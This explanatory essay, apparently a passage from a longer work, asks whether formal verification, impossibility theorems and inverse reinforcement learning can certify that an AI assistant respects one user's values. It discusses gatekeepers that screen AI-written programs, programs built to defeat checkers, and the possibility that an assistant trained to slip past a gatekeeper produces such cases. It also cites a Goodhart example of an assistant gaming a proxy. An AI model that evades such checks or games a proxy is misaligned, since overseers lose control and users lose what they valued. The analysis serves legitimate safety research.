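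With a world model, Ana's rule can be about when her phone rings instead of what her calendar contains. The paper suggests representing people by a set of actions they might take, and requiring the verifier to show that the specification holds for every one of those actions. A client might leave out his time zone, for example, so to pass the verifier, the assistant would have to ask about every call without a time zone or refuse it.

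Dalrymple and colleagues accept that Smith's gap between model and world remains. They reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. They also show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a property proved relative to the model will hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an assistant that takes 200 actions a day, with ε at one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 98% for a day and 55% for 30 days. The proof does not supply ε, so somebody has to estimate it from experience.

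Dalrymple and colleagues are more cautious about values. They rank ways of specifying safety from level 0, which has no specification, to level 7, which "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". Ana's six o'clock rule belongs at level 3, which uses hand-written rules for limited properties. At level 4, neural networks would connect terms such as "family event" to real situations. The researchers warn that even "harm" has disputed edge cases, and that learning what people want from data also has serious difficulties. They also cite Goodhart's law, by which a measure that tracks what people care about in normal conditions may stop doing so once a system optimises for it. Free time after six was a fair measure of Ana's time with her children until the assistant began moving calls to breakfast.

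The scheme suits respect in the sense of not violating someone's values, because it requires specifications that a system can satisfy completely. "No calls after six" qualifies, but "as much time with the children as possible" does not, unless somebody specifies how much is enough. The scheme fits Ana less well because its specifications, by definition, encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. That makes sense for a power grid, but no public deliberation would produce her rule about her brother. An engineer could substitute her rules without changing the mathematics, but would have to get them from her.

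Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on these ideas through a programme that Dalrymple used to direct. The programme's original plan included building a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the agency reported that it had changed course because of fast progress in AI. In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, the new director, Ammann, judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme has moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to tools for formal modelling and proof, with cybersecurity as the first application. Ammann lists learning and combining people's preferences among the open challenges. So as of 2026 the programme is working on better verification, mostly for things like software and hardware, and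 the top level of the specification scale is still only a description.

### When proofs become cheap

For a long time, the obvious objection to verification was how much work it took. Kleppmann's example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which had 8,700 lines of code in 2009. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. In December 2025 he predicted that AI would vastly reduce the work involved. Language models suit the task well because the checker rejects any bogus step they invent, and they try again. AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and a proof about Ana's calendar would take almost no work.

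Knowing which theorem to prove is still hard. Kleppmann expects the challenge to shift to knowing whether the proved properties are the ones people cared about. Ammann similarly writes that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

A machine-checked theorem about preferences applies only to people who satisfy its assumptions. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, used the proof language Lean to check John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected-utility theorem. The theorem is about lotteries, which assign a probability to each of several outcomes. If a person's preferences between lotteries satisfy certain axioms, we can assign numbers to the outcomes so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average. The proof is sound, and Li suggests uses for it in AI alignment. But one axiom, completeness, requires the person to prefer one of any two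 lotteries or be indifferent between them. Li calls this an idealisation. If Ana can't compare a job in the city with one in the country, the theorem doesn't apply to her. Checking the proof in Lean wouldn't reveal this, so somebody would have to ask her.

Ana would also find it hard to inspect the specification herself. Miranda proposes that a machine check the proof and a human check the statement, which works well in mathematics because the people who understand the statement also know what they meant by it. Ana knows what she means but can't read Lean, and the engineer who can read it doesn't know first-hand what she means. Kleppmann suggests that AI could translate between formal and ordinary language, and considers the risk of losing subtleties manageable, but in Ana's case that risk is considerable. "The assistant will not book anything after six" is a fair translation of her rule,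 and she would probably approve it, but it conceals all three of the failures above.

Ana could judge concrete cases more easily. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to find situations in which two candidate specifications differ. If one rule exempts family events and another doesn't, a program could come up with the school play and ask Ana whether she would want to go. She can answer that without knowing any logic. But the method misses errors that all the candidates share. If every version of the rule uses a calendar without time zones, they all treat the call from New York the same way, so the program never asks her about it.

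### Ranked rules

Two papers from 2026 apply formal methods to what AI systems do, and both are explicit about what they leave unproved. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, want machine-checkable ethical properties to guide an AI system from early in its training. They give each property a priority, and mark some as hard constraints that a system may violate only if every alternative violates one too. To compare two actions, a program counts the violations at each level:

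V_k(a) = the number of properties with priority k that action a violates.

The program then finds the highest priority level at which the two actions' violation counts differ and picks the action with fewer violations there. In one example, an attacker asks where somebody is. Telling the truth would endanger a life (priority 100) and lying would violate truthfulness (priority 50), so the program lies, without anyone having to write an exception for attackers.

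For Ana, this would fix one fault in the reward function, which let 101 extra evenings outweigh one unapproved message to her brother. If the rule about messages has priority 100 and evenings have priority 50, no number of extra evenings can outweigh an unapproved message.

Ties are more troublesome. Suppose Ana gives priority 100 both to sending her brother nothing unapproved and to never staying silent when a relative is dying. While she is on her flight, the hospital writes that her brother is dying. Sending him a message violates one property and silence violates the other, so the counts are equal and the program moves on to lower-priority properties. If a message would also break a minor rule, such as no mail outside office hours, the program sends nothing, so whether he hears from her depends on the office-hours rule. Drechsler and Plump want the program to report when its rules don't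 settle a case, which would let it hand the decision to a person, but it does so only if the counts are equal at every level.

The program also does not check the facts it receives, which are yes-or-no statements about each action, such as whether the action manipulates a person. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that a formally correct decision can still be wrong if the system that describes a conversation fails to recognise manipulation. Their evidence so far is a small program and a handful of invented scenarios, and they have not yet trained a model this way.

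### Actions that carry their own proof

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is that Ana's mail provider can't easily tell whether the company's code produced a particular message, even if the company has verified that code. A digital signature would show who sent the message, but not whether it complied with any policy. Gabbay proposes that an AI agent attach a short cryptographic proof to an action, showing that the action satisfies an agreed rule. The recipient can check the proof without trusting the agent or repeating its computations, and refuses the action if the check fails.

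The method turns logic into arithmetic. A true statement becomes 0 and a false one becomes a positive number. "t = u" becomes (t − u)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose the assistant may write to Ana's sister freely but needs approval for anyone else. Let r be the recipient's number, with 2 for the sister and 7 for the brother, and let a be 1 if Ana has approved the message and 0 if she hasn't. The rule "r = 2 or a = 1" becomes:

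(r − 2)² × (a − 1)²

An unapproved message to her brother gives 25 × 1 = 25, so the assistant can't produce a valid certificate. Approval changes the result to 25 × 0 = 0, so the assistant can produce one. The cryptography can also keep some of the data secret, so the mail provider could confirm that an approval is on record without seeing the record. Gabbay gives the mathematics and a plan for using it, but leaves building a practical system to future work.

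A certificate of this kind would free Ana from relying on the company's word that its verified code was the code that ran. But Gabbay states that a certificate does not show that its rule is the right one, and that this gap "cannot be closed by mathematics, logic or cryptography alone". The certificate also does not show how a came to be 1, so if Ana presses "approve" in anger at midnight, the message to her brother still goes out with a valid certificate.

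## Why no checker can certify every acceptable system

The proof about Ana's calendar covered a few lines of code that an engineer had kept simple enough to prove things about. But her assistant also writes and runs short programs of its own, such as one to tidy her mail, and these differ from day to day. The company wants a checker that can read any such program and report whether it is acceptable, for instance whether it will ever send her brother an unapproved message. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no checker can be right about every program.

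### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to work out, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. Suppose a program H could always do this. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of a program p and behaves as follows:

- If H reports that p stops when run on its own text, D runs forever.
- If H reports that p runs forever on its own text, D stops.

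When D runs on its own text, it runs forever if H reports that it stops, and it stops if H reports that it runs forever. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

If a program eventually stops, anyone can confirm this by running it long enough. But a program that is still running after a year might stop tomorrow. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) compares this to waiting for a kettle, which can confirm that it boils but not that it never will. No other method can eventually confirm every case of running forever either. If one existed, people could use it while running the program and would eventually learn whether the program stops, which would solve the halting problem.

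Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to almost any question about what programs do. A property of a program is semantic if it depends only on the program's behaviour, not on its code. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. According to the theorem, no algorithm can decide a non-trivial semantic property for all programs. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, notes that questions about a program's description are exempt, such as whether it has at most 100 states. This exemption doesn't help Ana, because she cares about what her assistant does.

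### Receipts for safe programs

Pérez-Acle applies these ideas to a gatekeeper that decides whether programs written by an AI assistant may run. One of its rules is that a program must never open the safe, which stands for any forbidden operation. Every verdict needs a "receipt", Pérez-Acle's term for a finite certificate that a machine can check in finite time. A permissive rulebook has receipts for allowed programs, and a prohibitive rulebook has them for forbidden ones. Could two such rulebooks together sort every program correctly?

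The prohibitive gatekeeper can be perfect for this rule. If a program opens the safe at step 5,000, the number 5,000 serves as the proof, and the gatekeeper checks it by running the program in isolation for 5,000 steps.

No checker can accept a proof of safety for every safe program without also accepting one for some unsafe program. A program might run another program until it stops, then open a vault it must keep locked. The first program is safe exactly when the second runs forever. A checker that accepted proofs for all safe programs and no unsafe ones could therefore confirm every case of a program running forever, which is impossible. Pérez-Acle takes this construction from *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), which uses it to argue that no algorithm can always tell whether an AI will do harm.

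Pérez-Acle also gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. A short program goes through the even numbers and opens the safe if it finds an exception. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸, but the conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote, so nobody could certify the program. In a simulation, a test that ran the program for a million steps detected no problem. At step 1,001, the same kind of test caught a program built on the false claim that every square is below one million.

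Many safe programs are easy to certify, such as those with no instruction that opens the safe. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would certify the Goldbach program. The theorem only rules out a single reliable rulebook that covers every safe program. Pérez-Acle shows how to build a program that any given rulebook misses. The program searches the rulebook for a receipt of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound rulebook can't contain that receipt, so the program searches forever and is safe. It is only slightly longer than the code that checks the receipts. The company could add this program to the rulebook as a special case, but the new rulebook would miss another program built the same way.

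### Secrets and unanswered mail

Neither rulebook can be complete for two other rules. Confidentiality requires a program to publish the same thing whatever the secret is. Suppose a program posts a daily notice for Ana's colleagues, which must not reveal whether she has applied for another job. If the program searches for a solution to a puzzle and posts the truth about her application only if it finds one, it keeps the secret exactly when the puzzle has no solution. The gatekeeper therefore can't confirm every program that keeps the secret.

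A checker can't confirm every leak either. Suppose another program posts "Ana is in today" at once if she has not applied, but if she has, it tries to solve a puzzle before posting the same words. If the puzzle has no solution, the notice never appears, and its absence reveals that she has applied. But nobody can tell a notice that will never appear from one that is late. Pérez-Acle assumes here that observers learn nothing from delays. If colleagues could draw conclusions from a late notice, the rule would have to be stricter.

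A program is responsive if it eventually answers every request. Suppose Ana's clients send numbered requests, and for request n a program works on a puzzle for n steps. It answers the client if it finds no solution in that time, and otherwise never answers. This program answers every request exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A second program, which has to solve the puzzle before answering anyone, fails its clients exactly when there is no solution. So the gatekeeper can confirm neither all the responsive programs nor all the unresponsive ones.

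Pérez-Acle proves that evidence can confirm membership in a category of visible behaviour only if a finite record is enough to establish it for every member, whatever the program does later. "Has opened the safe" meets this condition, but "never opens the safe" and "answers every request" do not. Pérez-Acle therefore advises phrasing requirements, where possible, as something a program visibly does. A rule that each program must begin by asking for Ana's approval would qualify. But Ana cares about whether the program will wait for her answer, which a record of the question doesn't show.

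### What a time limit costs

The company could stop every program after a fixed number of steps, T. The gatekeeper then only has to run the program in isolation for T steps to see whether it opens the safe. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case. Someone can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes early enough, the program can do this within T steps, which makes the prediction wrong.

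In a simulation with eight time limits, a checker that ran programs for the full limit judged all eight of these adversaries correctly. Every faster checker was wrong about its own adversary at all eight limits, including one that ran programs for half the limit and one that searched their text for the forbidden instruction.

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a big enough computer could answer every question about them. But a program with only 40 bytes of memory can be in 2³²⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶, and for some programs of a given size, an always-correct checker needs a number of steps proportional to the number of states.

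These results describe the worst case. Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30% of the unsafe programs among the longest, which had 24 instructions. A 64-step test missed two programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Longer tests did not eliminate errors about confidentiality, because some harmless programs publish the same endless text at different speeds and so look different whenever the test stops.

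The random programs suggest that the worst cases are rare among programs that nobody designed to cause trouble. They are weaker evidence about an AI assistant, whose programs are not random. If its training rewarded code for getting past the gatekeeper, the assistant might produce these cases much more often.

### Admitting enough programs

A gatekeeper can still be useful if it sometimes refuses a harmless program. Pérez-Acle's admission theorem uses three sets. P contains all the acceptable programs, O contains those that the gatekeeper must allow, and A contains those it does allow. The requirement is:

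O ⊆ A ⊆ P

The gatekeeper allows everything it must and nothing unacceptable. A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when an algorithm can decide membership in some set A between O and P. If the gatekeeper may never reach a verdict on some programs, it is enough that an algorithm can eventually confirm each member of such a set.

For Ana, the company could list templates for routine jobs, such as sorting mail into folders or finding a free afternoon, and leave out any instruction that sends a message. The gatekeeper could recognise these programs from their text and let them all through. None of them could write to her brother, but the gatekeeper would also refuse many harmless programs, such as one that sends her sister a birthday card. The Linux kernel uses a similar verifier for small extension programs and rejects those it can't prove safe.

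A crude list can exclude many safe systems. Pérez-Acle checked every possible toy system of a certain type with up to five states. A list that admitted only systems with no forbidden operation anywhere let through 72% of the safe systems with three states, but only 47% of those with five. Systems this small can be classified exactly, so these exclusions result from the list's simplicity, not from undecidability. But if O includes every acceptable program, A has to equal P, and for "never open the safe" no algorithm can confirm membership for every program in that set.

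The gatekeeper could also require the assistant to submit a proof with each program. It would still reject infinitely many safe programs, including the one that searches for its own receipt. But now that AI can write machine-checked proofs with little effort, Ana would probably lose few useful programs.

### Reliable, complete and fast

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, a revision of the March paper that denied alignment a formal target, considers speed as well. A sound checker never certifies a misaligned system, and a complete one certifies every aligned system, which the March version called generality. A checker is tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. Agarwal argues that a checker can have any two of these properties but never all three:

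- Reluplex and Marabou, which reason exactly about neural networks, are sound and complete for certain simple properties, but can take exponential time.
- Bound propagation is sound and fast. It calculates guaranteed limits on each layer's output in turn, but the limits can be too loose to certify a network that is in fact fine.
- A checker that always answers "aligned" is complete and fast, but not sound. Agarwal also puts reward scores from human feedback here, although a low score can reject an aligned system, so they are complete only if alignment means getting a high score.

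Agarwal used bound propagation to check whether a small network output at least 0.5 throughout a square region, as it was supposed to. The method certified parts covering up to 49% of the region but gave no verdict on parts covering 64% or more. Agarwal counts this as a failure of completeness. But the network was only 95% accurate on a grid of points, so its output may have fallen below 0.5 somewhere in the region. If it did, the method was correct not to certify the whole region.

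More seriously, the March version of the trilemma contradicted itself. It defined alignment as depending only on the function a system computes, meaning which output it gives for each input, but then assumed that two systems could compute the same function while only one of them was aligned. The theorem needed both claims, so it proved nothing. Some of the evidence Agarwal cited was about systems that agree on their training data and behave differently elsewhere, but such systems compute different functions. The May version removes the contradiction by assuming only that an aligned and a misaligned system can agree on any finite set of inputs.

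The argument still has a gap, which Agarwal's own example shows. A system receives a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 and one with θ = 0.06 give the same outputs except on inputs between those numbers, so a checker that tries only other inputs cannot tell them apart. Agarwal concludes that no fast, sound checker can be complete. But by Agarwal's definition the checker receives the system itself, so it can read θ and compare it with 0.05, which takes one step and is always right. The engineer proved Ana's calendar rule for every possible entry in the same way, by reading the code without trying any entries. The argument therefore works only against checkers that test a system by observing its outputs.

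The trilemma still holds because of Agarwal's other theorem, which rests on an older result that checking simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that computers can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which they can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, so if P and NP differ, no checker can be sound, complete and fast for all such networks. For systems that can carry out any computation, Rice's theorem rules out a sound and complete checker, however slow. Agarwal accepts that today's language models are not strictly systems of that kind, because they have fixed context windows and finite precision.

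For a system like Ana's assistant, then, the trilemma depends on P differing from NP. Agarwal thinks finite evidence would remain a barrier even if P equaled NP, but a checker that could read the network could then verify these properties exactly in polynomial time.

Nobody has settled whether P equals NP. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported on their blog that in October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is false. It says that a standard NP-complete problem called 3-SAT requires exponential time. Aaronson (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(n/√log n), where n is the size of the problem. This grows more slowly than any exponential but much faster than any polynomial. Taken at face value, the formula gives well over 10¹⁰⁰ steps for n = 1,000. The refutation weakens the case that exact checking must take exponential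 time, but Agarwal's trilemma depends only on the weaker assumption that it takes more than polynomial time.

### Building systems that can be checked

These impossibility results all concern checkers that must handle any system. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) argues that although no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, developers don't have to build arbitrary ones. If they start with components that provably have some property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it, everything they build will have it too. For example, each layer of an ordinary feed-forward network takes a fixed amount of computation, so a network with finitely many layers always stops.

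Suppose a judge function can say whether a given output is acceptable for a given input. If inputs are L bits long, a checker could run a network on all 2ᴸ of them and apply the judge to each output. This would settle in principle whether the network is acceptable, but a request of just 20 characters, at eight bits each, has about 10⁴⁸ possibilities. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge on each output as the system produces it. If the judge rejects the output, the system returns a default output that the judge accepts. The combined system always satisfies the judge, even if no one understands the network inside it. The filter on Ana's calendar works the same way.

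The filter requires at least one acceptable output for every input. Under Ana's values, there may be none, such as when the hospital writes during her flight. The same problem can arise without personal values, since two safety rules for a chemical plant could conflict in an emergency and leave no permitted action.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that halting machines give guarantees only for one fixed system at one moment. In his view, an AI that rewrites itself may become something the old certificate doesn't cover, and no algorithm can decide in general whether it will still be safe after the next change. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can keep a certificate permanently.

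That conclusion seems too strong. The company could replace the language model behind Ana's calendar every week, changing what the assistant proposes, and the theorem about the calendar would still hold as long as the filter stayed in place. Gumbau Mezquita says such shields sacrifice generality, since the assistant isn't allowed to rewrite the filter. That restriction matters little for Ana's calendar, but it would matter more if the company wanted an AI that could redesign every part of itself, including its safeguards.

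Großmann is more pessimistic about filters. He cites Sarah Ball and other researchers, who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones. They also found that filtering outputs is computationally intractable in some settings. This is a problem for a judge that has to recognise harm in free text, but much less of one for a judge that compares an address with B and looks up whether Ana has approved the message.

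Großmann acknowledges that the hardness results are about the worst case. He argues that this is still the right standard for a general guarantee, because even very rare failures become numerous when people use a system millions of times. He is right about the standard, but he can't get a failure rate from an impossibility theorem. The theorem shows only that each checker fails on some program, not how often anyone will run such a program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, similarly replies to Alfonseca and colleagues that their argument leaves room for practical work on safety.

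### The safe and the brother

In Pérez-Acle's theorems, opening the safe is just an instruction that somebody has marked as forbidden. If the instruction were "send an unapproved message to address B" instead, every step of the proofs would still work. Ana's attitudes explain why opening the safe is forbidden. If she made peace with her brother, the company could remove the mark, but it would be no easier to certify every program that never opens a safe. Agarwal's hardness result likewise concerns whether a network's outputs stay within numerical limits, which doesn't involve anyone's values.

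Rice's theorem doesn't show that values are too subjective to certify, because it applies equally to programs that control bank vaults. Some rules that come from subjective values, such as Ana's rule about evenings, are easy to certify.

Ana's attitudes determine what the checker has to check. Pérez-Acle leaves aside whose values a rule should encode, and Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. Ana's values also affect which programs the gatekeeper must allow. The company might consider it harmless to refuse a program that searches her mail for news of her brother and alerts her at once. But Ana might mind missing the hospital's letter more than anything else the assistant could do. That program would then have to be in O, and the company would know this only if it had learned it from her.

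## Whether choices reveal what a person values

The company can learn about Ana's values by asking her or by watching what she does. Watching has some appeal because she doesn't have to put her values into words. Suppose the assistant keeps her calendar clear after six, but a client rings her mobile directly on five evenings in one week, and she answers on three of them. To certify that the assistant respects her values, the company has to work out what those three answered calls show about what she values.

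Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning, a problem Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes one application, a model of travellers' preferences fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. A route planner only has to suggest good routes, but a certificate about Ana needs a reward function that represents what she values, which is much harder to establish.

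### Many rewards fit the same choices

Ng and Russell found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere. If nothing earns Ana any reward, answering the phone is exactly as good as ignoring it, so whatever she does is optimal.

Researchers can exclude this explanation by assuming that people choose better options more often, though not always. In a common version of this assumption, Ana's choices satisfy:

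log(P(answer) / P(refuse)) = Q(answer) − Q(refuse)

P is the probability that a person makes a given choice, and Q is the total value of that choice, including its later consequences, in units that depend on how noisy her choices are. If both options were worth nothing, she would choose each one half the time. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that a constant reward therefore no longer explains every pattern of choices.

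If Ana answers 60% of the time in the long run, the difference in value between answering and refusing is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. That difference is the same whether answering is worth 0.41 and refusing 0, or answering is worth 0 and refusing −0.41, so she might enjoy the calls or might only be avoiding something worse. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that a reward function equal to the logarithm of each choice's probability always fits the behaviour perfectly. For Ana, those rewards are −0.51 for answering and −0.92 for refusing, from which the company learns only how often she does each.

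Two reward functions can also predict the same choices while assigning rewards to different moments. Suppose a free evening is worth 2 to Ana, but a client she has refused is angry the next morning, which is worth −3 to her. Refusing then totals −1 and answering totals 0, so she usually answers. A reward function that assigns −1 to refusing and 0 to the client's anger predicts the same choices.

Now suppose the assistant gets good at calming clients, so nobody is angry in the morning. Under the first reward function, Ana is better off refusing, because the free evening no longer carries a penalty. Under the rival, refusing still reduces her reward by 1. An assistant built on the rival would keep putting clients through, even though Ana no longer had a reason to answer them.

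More observations of the same kind would not help distinguish the two reward functions, because both predict them equally well. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general result that, under this model of choice, behaviour alone determines a reward function only up to shifts of this sort.

Economists often get around this by assuming the value of one option in every situation, for example that doing nothing is worth zero, and then calculating the rest. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumption is wrong, the model may fit the observed behaviour perfectly but still make bad predictions about new situations. They also report a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine the rewards up to a constant. The company could compare weeks in which the assistant placates clients with weeks in which it doesn't.

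That proof assumes the company knows how Ana turns her values into choices, including how much less she cares about tomorrow than today. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that an arbitrarily small error about this discount can cause a large error in the inferred reward. On the paper's scale, where 1 is the greatest possible distance between two reward functions, the standard models cannot guarantee an error below 0.5. This is a worst case, and many people's rewards may be easier to infer. But a certificate needs a limit on the error, and the company can't establish that limit just by showing that its model of Ana is nearly right.

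### Values and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider what an observer can infer without assuming how rational a person is. They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and weaknesses. If π is the person's behaviour in every situation, then:

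p(R) = π

An observer who knows a person's behaviour π has to work out both the reward function R, which represents what the person values, and the planner p, which turns R into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore R and always produce π.

Several explanations therefore fit Ana's week:

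| What Ana values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Work more than free evenings | Well |
| Her children more than work | Well, except that she sometimes gives way when a client rings |
| Nothing | By a fixed routine that ignores rewards |
| Exactly what she does, such as answering on those three evenings | By taking whatever earns the most reward at once |
| The opposite of everything she does | By taking whatever earns the least reward at once |

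Nobody would believe the last three, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs. The first two are plausible, and what the assistant should do depends on which is true. It should let the client through if Ana values work more, but offer to turn him away if she values her children more and gives way under pressure.

Watching Ana in more environments does not solve this problem, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows what she would do in every situation, including when she is tired or under pressure.

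### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function produces the behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour. A degenerate pair needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines, so it is nearly as simple as a fitting pair can be.

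A realistic account of Ana would also have to specify how strongly a ringing phone affects her, whether she gives way more easily after a bad day, and which of her choices count as mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this added detail makes the true pair longer than the degenerate ones. They support the conjecture with evidence that people disagree about what is rational, and with the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality.

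A different part of their argument doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the true pair, and have the planner reverse the signs back before doing anything else, the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. So in a reasonable programming language, we can't use simplicity to distinguish Ana's values from their exact opposite. People must have some reason other than simplicity for rejecting the idea that she is trying to ruin her evenings and failing.

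The possible harm is large. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about regret, the difference between what a policy achieves and what the best policy would have achieved. If every reward function remains possible, then whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the greatest regret any policy could have.

Armstrong and Mindermann regard their result as an instance of David Hume's principle that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. This doesn't quite fit subjective values. It is a fact about Ana's attitudes that she values her children more than work, but her behaviour contains too little information to establish it. Someone who describes her three calls as a mistake is judging them by a norm, though the norm is Ana's own.

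The same ambiguity also arises outside subjective values. When a chess program loses, we can't tell from the loss alone whether it was trying to win and played badly or was trying to lose. But the company can often measure something about Ana's interests, such as whether she gets enough sleep, without deciding which of her choices were mistakes. To learn whether the calls matter to her, it needs evidence about her attitudes.

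Some of that evidence could in principle come from inside a person. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money, or she may believe from his confident play that he has the only hand that beats hers, and want to flatter him by letting him win. If Alice were a program, her code could show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she called when she expected to win or to lose. But a reader of the code would have to know that a variable named "cards" represented cards. Anyone trying to read Ana's values from her brain would have the same problem, without variable names to help.

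### How people manage it

People infer one another's values all the time, and often agree. A friend who saw Ana's face fall when the phone rang would probably conclude that she didn't want to answer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such inferences rely on normative assumptions about which values are likely and what counts as acting rationally, and that observing behaviour alone cannot supply these assumptions. People often agree because they share many of them.

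Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Shared assumptions also work best for typical people. A proof that relied on them would show what people who behave like Ana usually value, but Ana might be an exception.

Ana could tell the company, "I hate those calls, but I can't say no to him." This is strong evidence for the second explanation. But speaking is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too, and some planner would make her say the opposite of what she values. To use her testimony, the company has to assume that she usually means what she says, which is a modest assumption, much like Wright's presumption that people are not deceiving themselves. Ana did take three calls out of five, though, so the company has to decide whether to doubt what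 she says because of those calls or accept it as the explanation for them.

Her reasons might also reveal an explanation the company had missed, such as a contract that requires her to answer. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, warns that a learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. A commuter who always takes a slow bus may do so because they have no car, not because they like buses. Similarly, a model that doesn't include Ana's contract might wrongly infer that she loves work.

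The company could also state its assumptions about error. Suppose it assumes that Ana would always rather refuse, but gives way with probability q each time the client rings. If q is 0.6 and the evenings are independent, she will take at least three of five calls in about 68% of weeks, so her week is not unusual. If q is 0.1, this will happen in fewer than 1% of weeks, and the company should suspect that she wants to take the calls. The conclusion therefore depends on q, which the company can't work out from the three calls.

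*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) makes the more general assumption that attention takes effort and people give only as much of it as seems worthwhile. It derives inequalities that someone's choices must satisfy to fit this account. The result is a set of possibilities for what the person values and how much effort attention takes. For example, if Ana approves a call at seven because she misread the time, the method could attribute her approval to the effort of checking, though it might not rule out that she didn't mind the call.

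If the company states its assumption openly, the certificate would be that the assistant respects Ana's values provided she gives way about as often as the company supposes. Experts could examine that assumption, and so could Ana, who may know better than they do how often she gives way. But Skalse and Abate's results suggest that even a good approximation of how she chooses may not be good enough.

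### Guarantees for every candidate

The company may not have to find out which explanation is right. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start with the set F of all reward functions that fit the evidence. Each new piece of evidence can remove some of them. They write that most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of F and proceed as if it were the true one. They propose choosing the option x whose worst loss is smallest:

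minimise over x: the maximum of L(r, x) over all r in F

L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward function. When the client rings, the assistant could put him through, turn him away, or send Ana a short message asking which she wants. Suppose the losses are:

| Option | If she values work more | If she values her children more | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put him through | 0 | 10 | 10 |
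| Turn him away | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Ask Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The assistant should ask Ana. The company could then certify that the loss is at most 1, whichever explanation is true. This resembles the rule for questions Ana has left open, except that here she may know exactly what she values, and only the company is uncertain.

The guarantee depends on the true reward function being in F. If an interruption spoils Ana's evening as much as a call does, asking could leave her 10 worse off, and the certificate would be wrong. The company could add this possibility to F, but then asking would no longer be safe. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, F contains every reward function if we assume nothing about how Ana chooses, and the guarantee is then worthless. So the method still needs normative assumptions, although they can be weaker than those needed to identify a single reward function.

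Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that even the best option may lose too much in the worst case. The company would then have to gather more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee. An assistant that asks about everything might also be safe under every explanation but too tiresome to use.

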